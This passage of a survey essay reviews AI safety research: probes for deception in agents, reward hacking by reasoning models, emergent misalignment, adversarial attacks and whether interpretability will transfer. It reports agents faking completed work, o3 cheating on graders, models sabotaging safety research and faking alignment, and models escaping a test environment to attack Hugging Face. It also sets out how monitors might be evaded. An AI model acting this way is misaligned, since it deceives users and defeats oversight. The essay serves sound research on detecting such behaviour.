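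Later studies found the distinction in many more models. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) computed directions from 203 pairs of prompts in 11 models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Its title indicates that the most informative depth changes with model size, so the best layer in a small model may not be the best in a large one.

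*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tracked the distinction between test prompts and ordinary ones through the stages of training. Probes could already detect it in base models. They did considerably better after supervised fine-tuning and about equally well after the later stages. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 in every model. The finding therefore held across training stages, but 0.7 is a modest score. A probe at that level ranks a random pair of test and ordinary prompts in the wrong order about three times in ten, and choosing the best layer after seeing the results makes the score look better than an operator could expect.

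If a model recognises that it is in a test of lie detectors, it might behave differently than in ordinary use, which would make the detector's measured accuracy misleading. Cooney and colleagues know of no study that has examined this directly. Agents need a separate test because the probes above distinguish between labelled prompts, whereas an agent may encounter the first sign that its environment is artificial only after many steps.

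### What changes in an agent

An agent differs from a chat model in three ways that affect monitoring. It takes many steps, and each step is another chance for a false alarm. Much of its input comes from tools, so a probe may react to something in a file that is unrelated to the agent's intentions. The agent may also store notes outside the conversation and read them back later, and until it does, the notes are not in the activations that a probe can read.

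*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated applications such as email and shopping, under pressures that might lead to a misleading report. In one task, the agent had to forward a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another wrote its own text file under the original filename, sent it and reported success. Without the tool record, nobody could tell which report was honest. Across the 477 tasks, the share of runs judged deceptive ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

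The researchers trained a probe to detect explicit false claims in these runs. It had an AUROC of 0.979, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% it caught only 7 of 37 deceptive runs. At 2% it caught 21, and at 5% all 37. These false-alarm rates are per turn, and the runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a rate of 1% per turn would interrupt about 15% of honest runs, because

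1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.15,

and a rate of 5% would interrupt more than half of them. A score that looks excellent for single answers can be impractical for an agent.

Zhang and colleagues replayed the agents' finished transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probe on that model's activations rather than the agents' own. Their result shows that a probe can help audit a transcript, but they did not recheck whether agents represent their own deception.

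*Telling FIBS* provides that recheck. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, instructions for a hidden second task the user had not requested. After each step they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and computed the contrast between the two replies from the agent's own activations. The agent tasks differed considerably from the training conversations, which were mostly artificial and few of which contained any reasoning.

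The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two collections of agent tasks, slightly above the best monitors that read only the agent's actions (0.977 and 0.976). The advantage was clearer at a 1% false-alarm rate, where the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the hidden task began than a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3 did. Probe design also mattered in one case, when Kimi K3 was itself the agent. Probes that combined many tokens and layers scored 0.98, compared with 0.89 for an ensemble of linear probes that read a single token.

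This is strong evidence that the method works in agents, but the test was favourable in several ways. The researchers told the agents to pursue the hidden task, so the results do not cover goals that an agent might develop without instructions. They also set the thresholds on the same runs they used to measure detection. In the longer set of tasks, they had to ask specifically about a "hidden side task", because vaguer questions caused too many false alarms. An operator would not usually know in advance which question to ask.

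The evidence on refusal in agents is mostly behavioural. In 2024 Priyanshu Kumar and colleagues found that models which refused harmful requests as chatbots often carried them out when they controlled a web browser. Barez and colleagues cite work in which long conversations weakened models' ability to recognise and refuse unsafe requests. Refusal learned in chat therefore carries over only partly. We cannot tell from behaviour alone whether the refusal direction is weaker in an agent, or is just as strong but influences the choice of an action less than it influences the first word of an answer.

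### Goals in memory and tools

All these monitors work only if the model's activations contain what they are meant to detect. Some critics of this research doubt that this will hold for agents, because they see the software around a model as part of the system that pursues a goal. As developers add memory and tools, a plan may come to exist partly in stored notes and partly in the sequence of tool calls. A probe developed on the model alone might then detect nothing unusual while the whole system worked towards something harmful, even if the model's weights had not changed.

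Storing a goal in external notes is not enough to hide it from a probe that reads the model's activations at every step, because the notes influence the model only when it reads them, and their content then passes through its activations. The goal would also have to be so spread out that no single step revealed it, or the decisive work would have to happen in software that contains no model.

The evidence so far supports each side on a different point. The agent experiments in *Telling FIBS* show that probes can follow a hidden task through many tool calls. But the goal in those runs came from the agent's instructions, so the experiments do not test a goal spread over memory and tools. The results for the business customers and the mathematics model show that whether a probe finds a hidden goal can depend on the surrounding text, even when the weights stay the same. That supports the critics'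 claim that one cannot certify a model apart from its surroundings, but in both cases the probe was reading a single model in a single conversation.

A direct test would compare the probe's detection rates for the same agent on the same task, with and without external memory. Neither *Telling FIBS* nor *AgentDecept* reports such a comparison, so the central claim, that goals can move to places a probe can't read as the software grows, remains a plausible conjecture.

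## Failures of older systems that returned in newer ones

Knowledge of how systems fail might carry over to new ones even when particular features, circuits and probes do not. An engineer who knows that trained models exploit flaws in their scoring can look for this in a new model without understanding its internals. Adversarial examples, reward hacking and emergent misalignment give some idea of how much such knowledge has helped. Researchers had studied the first two in older systems before encountering them again in language models. They discovered the third in language models and had not expected it.

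### Adversarial examples in image classifiers

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier give the wrong answer. This was puzzling because the same classifiers did well on new photographs. The researchers guessed that the altered images were so improbable that they never turned up in ordinary testing, yet lay close to almost every normal image, much as fractions lie close to every point on the number line.

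In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that small changes to an image can fool neural networks because the networks behave largely linearly. A weighted sum over thousands of pixels can change a great deal even if each pixel changes very little. They argued that this linearity also explained why an altered image often fools networks with different architectures and training data.

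Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. For them a feature is any function f that gives a number for an image x. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0,

and robust if it stays useful under the worst permitted change δ to each image:

average of [minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

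The shape of a cat's ears is a robust feature, because a tiny change to the pixels leaves it intact. A faint texture that is more common in photographs of cats may be just as useful for classifying images, but a tiny change can reverse what it indicates. Networks learn both kinds of feature because ordinary training reinforces any feature that improves classification.

Ilyas and colleagues altered the CIFAR-10 training images very slightly, so that a standard network put each one in a different class, and relabelled each image with that class. To a person, the labels looked wrong. A new network trained on these images still classified 63.3% of normal test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for one trained on the original data. In a stricter version of the experiment, every image of a given class got the same wrong label, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer.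 Accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. The invisible changes must therefore carry real information about the classes.

If this explanation is right and different networks learn the same fragile patterns, architectures that learn well from the mislabelled images should also be fooled more often by images altered for another network. Ilyas and colleagues found this relationship across five architectures.

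They did not claim to have found the only cause. Preetum Nakkiran had already constructed adversarial examples that don't use fragile features, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) attributes such cases to blind spots in a particular network's weights. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose superposition as a deeper cause, because overlapping features let many small disturbances add up. In toy networks, more superposition generally made a network easier to fool, and training it to resist altered inputs reduced the superposition. In a real image classifier, they could test only the second relationship, with the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders as an indirect measure of superposition. If Cammarata is right that image networks with improved architectures have little superposition, those networks should also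 be harder to fool. Checking whether they are would be a useful test of this account.

### From explanation to defence

None of these explanations has led to a reliable defence. Ilyas and colleagues did produce a training set from which ordinary training gave a much more robust network, but to build it they needed a network already made robust by adversarial training, which includes altered examples in the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues had used this technique in 2014, so it did not depend on the later explanation. It also requires extra computing and somewhat reduces accuracy on normal images. Other defences did worse, and according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), researchers later broke more than 50 that leading conferences had published.

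Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, say that even the simplest version of the problem, in which small changes to an image's pixels make a classifier mislabel it, remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. They argue that the problem is harder with language models. Researchers working on images could limit the size of the change and count the wrong labels, but a user can send a language model any text, and whether the reply is harmful is a matter of judgement. Automated search could find the worst inputs for image classifiers, but skilled people still find more effective attacks on language models than automated search does.

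The vulnerability has returned. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on recent production models from seven developers. That total does not separate reasoning models from other language models, so it doesn't show whether reasoning made them more or less vulnerable.

Ilyas and colleagues warned that networks would remain vulnerable unless training explicitly discouraged them from using fragile features. They were right about the type of failure, but their mechanism explains only part of how it occurs in language models. Many successful attacks on these models use role play or persuasion, which people can read and understand, so a theory about patterns that people cannot see does little to explain them.

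### Reward hacking before language models

Fragile features are useful to a classifier because training measures only whether its answers are right. Reward hacking arises in a similar way, because reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour that defeats the score's purpose. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) traces the concern to Norbert Wiener in 1960. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, listed reward hacking among five problems for researchers to work on. The other four were negative side effects, scalable oversight, safe exploration and robustness to distributional change (*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, 2021).

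Six months later, Amodei and Jack Clark described a clear case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). An agent was learning to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress towards the finish. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished, but scored on average 20% more than human players. The researchers were already writing about reward hacking as a general problem, but they had assumed that the score in their own benchmark would reflect the goal of winning the race.

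Their post suggested learning from human demonstrations, from human feedback, or from many similar games. It also warned, correctly as it turned out, that if a neural network learned the reward, adversarial examples for that network might create regions of high reward that matched no reasonable goal.

### Measuring over-optimization

Developers of chat models later trained them on this kind of learned reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is optimized too strongly against such a reward. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights as the "gold" standard instead. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and trained smaller reward models on most of these. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models to check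 whether the gold score still rose as the scores from these imperfect copies rose.

They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far a model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. When the system simply picks the best of n sampled answers according to the copy, the gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and under reinforcement learning it follows

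R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are fitted constants. Both curves rise and then fall. The first peaks at d = α/2β. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the gold score climbs to 1.25 at d = 2.5 and drops back to 0.8 by d = 4, while the score on the copy keeps rising. A developer who watched only the copy would see steady improvement throughout.

Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from experiments with up to 1,000 sampled answers, then confirmed it with up to 60,000. Larger reward models gave better gold scores, and β changed smoothly with their size. Larger language models gained less from the optimization but did not over-optimize more. An explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model had only the same effect as stopping early. These results measure agreement with another network, not with people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment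 Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences.

Some developers guard against the problem in practice, as DeepSeek did when it kept preference rewards to the end of R1's training.

### Reasoning models that cheat knowingly

Programs that check a reasoning model's answers avoid the problems of a learned reward, but the model can exploit any flaw in them. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of software tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often on a second set, where it could see the whole scoring function, and it cheated in every run of one of those tasks. The model got no reward in these tests, and METR takes the cheating as evidence of habits the model had learned in training.

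Unlike the boat agent, which had no idea what a race was for, o3 could describe what its users wanted. When METR asked it ten times whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. Telling it not to cheat had little effect on another task, where it planned to cheat in 80% of 20 runs with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, 70% when told not to reward hack, and 95% when told to use only methods the designer had probably intended. With so few runs, the differences mean little. These results show that understanding human goals is not enough to stop an agent from exploiting the score, although in 2016 one could hope it would be.

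Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested whether reinforcement learning is responsible for specification gaming. They built eight situations in which a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, a sales assistant could meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale. They compared four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning. The rate of exploitation rose in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The smallest rise was in Olmo 3, whose starting version had already been trained on the written reasoning of other reasoning models. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the coding situations and 43% in the others, which would be expected if the models had learned this behavior mainly from coding tasks. Part of the increase may reflect ability, because some of the models from before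 reinforcement learning could not get far enough in the harder tasks to exploit them.

Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that benchmarks give conflicting results on whether more capable models cheat more often. The methods of cheating have become more elaborate, however. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test broke out of their restricted environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first saw this mainly as a security problem, and later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Cotra (2026), one of the outside investigators, admits in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* to having badly underestimated the scale of the incident and how much the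 agents cooperated.

OpenAI had a more specific warning. According to Rogero, a crash in early July revealed that its models had been exploiting an internal software system for over two months. The company fixed the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the models found another way to use the same system, and the attack followed.

### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

The 2016 post on the boat agent discussed how to specify a reward, but not what else an agent might learn from exploiting one. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Its main result, as Jose and Stastny describe it in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), was that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. Rogero adds that training on human feedback removed the bad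 behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

This had been partly foreseen. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which rewarding some kinds of cheating led to worse ones. But few people would have guessed the most successful remedy, inoculation prompting, from the boat agent. Developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but the cheating no longer leads to other misbehaviour.

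Jose and Stastny reproduced the spread and the remedy in Llama 3.3, using 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. In another replication, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the remedy in the models they tested. Jose and Stastny then tried to inoculate the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. In interviews, the model then approved of reward hacking, even when challenged. After reinforcement learning, however, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had neither the documents nor the prompt. The model's stated views on cheating were therefore a poor guide to what it would learn from cheating.

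### A failure that nobody predicted

Jan Betley and colleagues had reported the wider phenomenon, emergent misalignment, earlier in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course. The code alone therefore could not be the cause. Experts whom Betley and colleagues surveyed before publication had not expected the result.

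In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) explain that the effect is surprising because people would describe the training as "writing insecure code" and the result as "being generally evil", and the first description does not suggest the second. They got the same effect by training models on bad advice in eight fields, including car maintenance and personal finance, and they also found it in models without safety training. It appeared again when they used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so the model could not have copied the malicious behavior from training examples. They suggest that training instead draws on something already present in the model.

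Their candidate is the persona features described earlier. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, blocking similar directions during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, which supports the idea. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced such features to stories about villains in pretraining text. But fine-tuning on those human-written texts did not reliably produce the effect, while fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on them did. The source of the features is therefore only part of the explanation.

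Other researchers doubt that a shift towards a bad character fully explains emergent misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports that 5.9% of coherent answers counted as misaligned after fine-tuning on harmless aesthetic preferences, compared with 4.0% in another study that used harmful code. The two studies may not be closely comparable, but the result is hard to reconcile with any explanation that depends on bad intent in the training data.

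The explanations have so far been of limited help in predicting misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Developers might eventually be able to use this to spot problems before they train. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight models and thirteen datasets and found no clear relationship between susceptibility and model size. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment also misbehaved in quite different ways, so predicting only the overall rate would leave out much of what a developer needs to know.

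### How much foresight helped

| | Adversarial inputs to language models | Reward hacking in reasoning models | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type foreseen? | Yes, from image classifiers | Yes, by 2016 at the latest | No |
| Form foreseen? | Mostly not | Flaws in learned rewards, yes; knowing and coordinated cheating, no | No |
| Mechanism known? | Several partial accounts | Yes for the basic failure, less so for its spread | Only afterwards, and disputed |
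| Practice changed in time? | Better testing, but no reliable defence | In part | No, though remedies followed within months |

Reward hacking had the clearest mechanism of the three failures, and researchers had the longest warning of it, yet it has done the most visible damage. Knowing that training will exploit a flawed score does not show developers where the flaw is. They still have to search for flaws in each new environment, and more capable models find ones that the developers missed.

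Researchers found useful remedies for emergent misalignment by trial and error before they agreed on a mechanism, though they could only start once somebody had found the problem. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to suppress it in a model trained on insecure code. Inoculation prompting also worked in several experiments, although Rogero notes that nobody understands well why it does.

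Three cases are too few to estimate how often foresight succeeds, and they are not a random sample. People remember adversarial examples and reward hacking because both came back. They are less likely to remember a warning about a failure that never happened or that a careful engineer prevented. Knowing which accidents occurred also makes old warnings seem more precise than they were. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five problems from 2016 to real cases, which shows that the categories apply but not that they would have helped anyone predict those cases. Emergent misalignment could also fit under "robustness to distributional change", since the model misbehaves on questions unlike its training data, but nobody used that category to predict it. The expert survey by Betley and colleagues is better evidence about foresight because it recorded what people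 expected before they knew the answer, and neither of the older failures has a comparable record.

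## Can general understanding guard against failures in systems not yet built?

Early warnings about reward hacking described the type of failure correctly but did not show developers where the flaws would be. Some researchers hope that a deeper understanding of neural networks would do better and give some protection even against failures that nobody has imagined. The argument for this needs four premises:

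1. Future AI systems will share important properties with present ones.
2. Research on present systems can find those properties and separate them from the peculiarities of one model.
3. Failures that nobody has foreseen will depend on those properties.
4. People will recognize the connection and act on it in time.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. For instance, emergent misalignment may depend on persona features that many models share, but nobody made that connection until after the misalignment had appeared.

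### How losses compound

Suppose that a finding has a 0.7 chance of surviving a major change, such as the move from chat models to reasoning models. This number and the others in this calculation are only illustrations, because nobody has measured such rates. If the changes are independent, the chance of surviving three of them is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34.

However, a finding's chances of surviving successive changes are probably not independent. If 70% of findings survived every change and the other 30% failed at the first, a finding picked at random would still have a 0.7 chance of surviving three changes. The truth probably lies between independence and this extreme, so a finding that has survived one change deserves more trust at the next.

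The result also depends on how easily researchers can derive a finding again after it fails. If s is the chance that it survives a change and r the chance that researchers can restore it when it does not, the chance of still having it afterwards is

s + (1 − s)r.

With s = 0.7 and r = 0.6, this is 0.88 per change and 0.68 after three. If researchers can start afresh on the newest system, earlier failures don't matter, and they need only a method that works on that system. But restoring a finding doesn't always restore its use. Researchers easily recomputed the refusal direction for each reasoning model by subtracting averages, but they could no longer erase it without damaging other abilities.

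Re-derivation does not make the last two premises more likely, namely that an unforeseen failure depends on the finding and that people act in time. If each has a 0.5 chance, the overall chance of protection is about 0.09 without re-derivation and 0.17 with it. Ten independent findings, each with a 0.09 chance, would give a chance of about 0.6 that at least one helps. They would not be independent, though, because a company slow to respond to one warning will probably be slow to respond to the others.

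### Reusing research on a different kind of AI

The first AI system capable of serious harm might not be a language model like today's. It might learn mainly by updating a memory after release, rely on conventional symbolic programs for much of its reasoning, or learn to act before it learns much about the world. Current work on making language models behave as people intend could still be useful.

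Behavioural tests transfer most directly because they need only a system's inputs and outputs. Researchers could also repeat whole experiments, for example by giving the new system coding tasks with exploitable tests and seeing whether cheating spreads to other behaviour, as it did in language models. Some tools for examining activations might work too, because a system with broad knowledge needs only a little of it at any moment. It should therefore be possible to describe the system in terms of a few active parts, whether or not it contains superposition. Research on the chain of thought would transfer worst, since another kind of system might not write out its reasoning.

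The main objection to reusing tests is that a test can run on a new system without measuring what it used to measure. A questionnaire that identifies language models prone to flattery might not help predict how a different system behaves. Defenders of reuse reply that systems trained on the same world may come to represent it, and so generalize, in similar ways. The evidence for that is modest, since much of the apparent convergence between networks disappeared once researchers corrected for network size. It is therefore safer to reuse experimental designs than to reuse results from language models.

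In indirect transfer, developers would use trustworthy language models to monitor a new system's actions, search for its faults and help train it. This would protect people even if the new system shared nothing internally with the old ones, so it does not depend on the first premise. It does require the language models to report honestly on work that people find hard to check. The same models could also speed up the building of dangerous systems.

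### What researchers hold fixed

Matt Farr and colleagues doubt that present interpretability methods will keep working as AI systems advance. In their project *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities (MoSSAIC)*, published on the research site Groundless, they observe that interpretability researchers usually study weights and activations and take the architecture, operating system and hardware for granted. An advanced AI system might change what these researchers take for granted and so escape their attempts to interpret it.

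The argument draws on three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr described in 1982. For a cash register, the computational level is addition, the algorithmic level is the procedure for adding in base ten, and the implementation level is the gears. For a language model, the three levels are predicting the next token, the attention layers and MLPs that do this, and the chips they run on. The "substrate" in the project's name covers the two lower levels. Simon and colleagues compare Marr's levels with three ways of studying networks: a physics of learning, a biology of internal mechanisms, and a psychology of abilities, personality and goals. They expect people to need all three approaches.

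Safety work based on internal mechanisms assumes that the structure of AI systems will stay fixed enough for the tools to keep working, and that researchers can reliably extrapolate from this structure to claims about safety. The first assumption has failed only mildly so far. Mamba removed the attention heads that many tools relied on, but within about a year researchers had derived a hidden form of attention from its equations. The second has held up less well, even where the architecture stayed the same. Two small transformers can add equally well with different algorithms, and a probe that caught one model's false denials to business customers missed nearly all of those it made to other customers.

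More radical changes could invalidate both assumptions. A system might modify its own architecture faster than people could study it, or recast a forbidden plan in terms that no longer trigger a deception detector. Harm could also come from several systems that each do something innocuous. In 2024, Jones and colleagues demonstrated a simple version of this by splitting a harmful coding task between two models. A well-guarded model did the difficult but harmless parts and a weaker model did the easy harmful ones, so nobody had to break the guarded model's safety training. The same debate also covers goals that spread into memory and tools, for which there is still little evidence.

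One response is to use fields such as decision theory to look for principles that hold for any intelligent system, whatever its substrate. Such general principles leave out details that can matter in practice. For example, quicksort and mergesort both take, on average, a number of steps proportional to n log n to sort a list of n items. Quicksort is often faster on real computers because it uses memory in a more orderly way, which the general analysis leaves out. Similarly, the principle that capable agents tend to acquire resources may be true without identifying which model will do so, or when.

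The project's answer is to have AI tools translate an expert's informal insight into a separate formal theory for each substrate. In the earlier calculation, this would raise r rather than s, because the theories would still fail but could be replaced quickly. This is still a proposal, and it assumes that AI tools will be able to do the mathematics but will still need human guidance.

### A physics of learning

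Simon and colleagues are more optimistic about durable theory, and argue partly by comparison with physics. Theorists of learning can solve the deep linear network exactly, as physicists can solve the hydrogen atom. They let a network's width go to infinity, as physicists do with the number of particles in a gas. Their scaling laws are like the laws of Kepler and Hooke in earlier physics. Simon and colleagues also note that engineers built steam engines before anyone had a theory of heat, and that the later theory, thermodynamics, explained much more than engines.

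Thermodynamics also illustrates what protection from a general theory might look like. An engine that takes heat from a source at temperature T_hot and releases it at T_cold can turn at most

1 − T_cold/T_hot

of that heat into work. Between 600 and 300 kelvin the limit is 50%, and it applies to engines that nobody has designed yet. But an engineer can't use this law to predict which boiler will burst. A comparable law of learning might exclude some kinds of behaviour in all future networks and still leave developers to find most failures one at a time.

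A theory could also help developers anticipate when other tools will fail. Interpretability researchers usually assume that features lie along directions in activation space, that only a few features matter for any one input, and that a behaviour depends on a limited set of parts. Simon and colleagues want theorists to work out the training and data conditions under which these assumptions hold. Developers could then tell, before changing an architecture, whether their probes were likely to keep working. This is a more modest aim than predicting the failures themselves.

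Sceptics object that safety depends on a model's high-level behaviour, which such a theory is too fine-grained to describe. Simon and colleagues agree that learning mechanics is the furthest of the three sciences from a model's psychology. They hope that interpretability will connect the two, but that connection hardly exists yet. The practical successes of learning theory concern tasks such as choosing a learning rate, which are only distantly related to a model's goals.

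### Could the physics of 1935 predict the fate of the Sun?

Lawrence Chan and Dmitry Vaintrob, a researcher who works on theories of learning, debated the comparison with physics in the comments on Chan's post *The paper that killed deep learning theory*. Vaintrob imagined people who feared that the Sun would destroy the Earth and knew only the physics from before the Second World War. They would have rough idealizations of how hot bodies glow, puzzling new observations of the light from atoms, an exact account of hydrogen, several useful limits and a few crude instruments. None of this would explain the Sun, but further work along the same lines led to a theory that did. Vaintrob sees sparse autoencoders, infinite-width limits and modular addition as similar beginnings. On this view, a theory explains only a tiny fraction of what people observe until enough of it has been worked out, so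 its early failures are weak evidence that it is on the wrong track.

Chan replied that physicists of the time already knew a great deal about the Sun. In 1925 Cecilia Payne-Gaposchkin had worked out the composition of stellar atmospheres from their light. Francis Aston's measurements had shown that four hydrogen nuclei weigh about 0.7% more than the helium nucleus they can form, and Arthur Eddington had argued that the missing mass powered the Sun. Physicists also knew how the brightness of stars varies with their mass, and had identified white dwarfs and neutron stars as possible end states. Vaintrob accepted the corrections and said he had meant the original picture as a cartoon.

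| The Sun, by the mid-1930s | Nearest equivalent in the theory of deep learning in 2026, according to Chan |
|---|---|
| Its composition and source of energy | Only rudimentary ideas about how training produces capable systems |
| Statistical relations between stars' mass, brightness and temperature | Scaling laws |
| Two possible end states | Perhaps the infinite-width and infinite-depth limits, which describe real networks poorly |
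| A timescale from the fossil record | The observation that deep learning works well in practice |

One can roughly estimate the Sun's lifetime without knowing how fusion works in detail. If a tenth of the Sun's mass M turns from hydrogen into helium and loses 0.7% of its mass in the process, the energy released is 0.007 × 0.1 × Mc², where c is the speed of light. Dividing this by the Sun's output of about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts gives a lifetime of around ten billion years. Later physicists needed a theory of the weak nuclear force to calculate the rate of fusion, and for decades they found that the Sun seemed to emit fewer neutrinos than predicted, but neither problem would have changed this estimate much.

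Lord Kelvin had applied the same principle, conservation of energy, in the nineteenth century and estimated the Sun's age at about 20 million years. The principle was right, but Kelvin did not know about radioactivity or the energy contained in mass. Chan thinks no amount of further theory could have corrected the estimate without those discoveries. Kelvin's mistake is the closest example in the exchange to the problem of unknown failures. Conservation of energy constrained the answer only for someone who knew every important source of energy. The sign that one was missing came from outside physics, in fossils far older than Kelvin's estimate of the Sun's age.

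The knowledge that proved general enough therefore consisted of laws that hold in both a laboratory and a star, together with measurements that connected the two. Hydrogen emits the same spectral lines in both places, which is how astronomers could tell what the Sun contained. Neural network researchers have no equally dependable link between models, because separately trained models often divide the same material among their features in different ways. Even with their knowledge, physicists in 1935 had narrowed down the Sun's possible futures but had not established which one it would have. AI researchers face the added difficulty that the design of their systems changes every few months.

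Chan wants more investment in theory, but asks that any theory claiming to explain large parts of deep learning either offer a new insight comparable to relativity or quantum mechanics or produce striking experimental results. In *Quick Paper Review*, Chan says that nearly all the people who build AI systems and the independent researchers who study their safety are pessimistic about theory.

### Explanations found afresh for every network

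Paul Christiano, executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an unusually ambitious plan in *Returning to ARC* (2026). ARC wants to find mechanistic explanations of how a network behaves in training, use them to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and build those predictions into a better training objective. The plan depends on every regularity in a computation having an explanation, whether the computation simulates billiard balls or runs a language model. It also depends on the explanation being not much harder to find than the network was.

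ARC uses "explanation" to mean something that lets a computer estimate what a network will do by analysing its workings, with less computation than running the network many times. People don't have to be able to read it. When asked about a chess network, Christiano said an explanation should give the chance of winning from a given position with less computation than playing out the games. If the network sometimes stopped trying to win, the estimate would fall in those positions, even though the explanation did not contain the word "trying".

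This feature makes the plan relevant to failures nobody has named. An operator could ask how likely an investigation of some incident is to uncover something terrible, without specifying what. Christiano says this probability should jump if a model began trying to take control. The method would miss an attempt so thorough that an investigation would find nothing, and he says handling such cases requires further philosophical work.

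The plan also largely avoids the compounding problem, because ARC would search for a new explanation of each network, so only the search method has to keep working as networks change. Christiano hopes to run the search by gradient descent so that it scales with training, and would abandon any method that scaled worse than training does.

ARC cannot yet do this even for the simplest networks. Christiano writes that explaining AlgZoo, ARC's own collection of tiny models, would be "a huge milestone". One commenter reports having calculated the exact accuracy of several AlgZoo models from their weights, including one with 432 weights, but has kept the code private. Another commenter made the more basic objection that a complete account of the network would not determine which of its behaviours count as failures, because whether an action serves someone's intentions depends on the person, the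 situation and the consequences. Christiano partly addresses this by leaving the judgement to people in his question about the investigation, but that would not help if the investigators disagreed or judged badly.

Christiano puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and thinks it less likely than not that explanations are practical to find. He gives an example of the overall benefit in which the next few years of work might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. These are only his own estimates, and he runs ARC, but they are specific enough for others to dispute. He also expects that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

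Christiano also argues directly that future systems will resemble present ones. In 2016, before transformers existed, he guessed that powerful AI might combine large neural networks with memory and attention and train them by reinforcement learning. This fits the systems of 2026 well, and he expects the remaining changes before broadly superhuman AI to be no larger. One successful guess, picked out afterwards by the person who made it, is limited evidence, but it does weaken the assumption that each new generation of AI must be radically different from the last.

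### Explanations that come too late

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie is sceptical of nearly every argument that interpretability will make AI safer. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Segerie says that the field explains surprises after the fact instead of predicting them. Researchers discovered the sudden improvement in copying by measuring the model's behaviour, and only then linked it to induction heads. They also discovered grokking before anyone explained it. Segerie suggests that reading the latest conference papers would be a better way to learn what future systems will be like.

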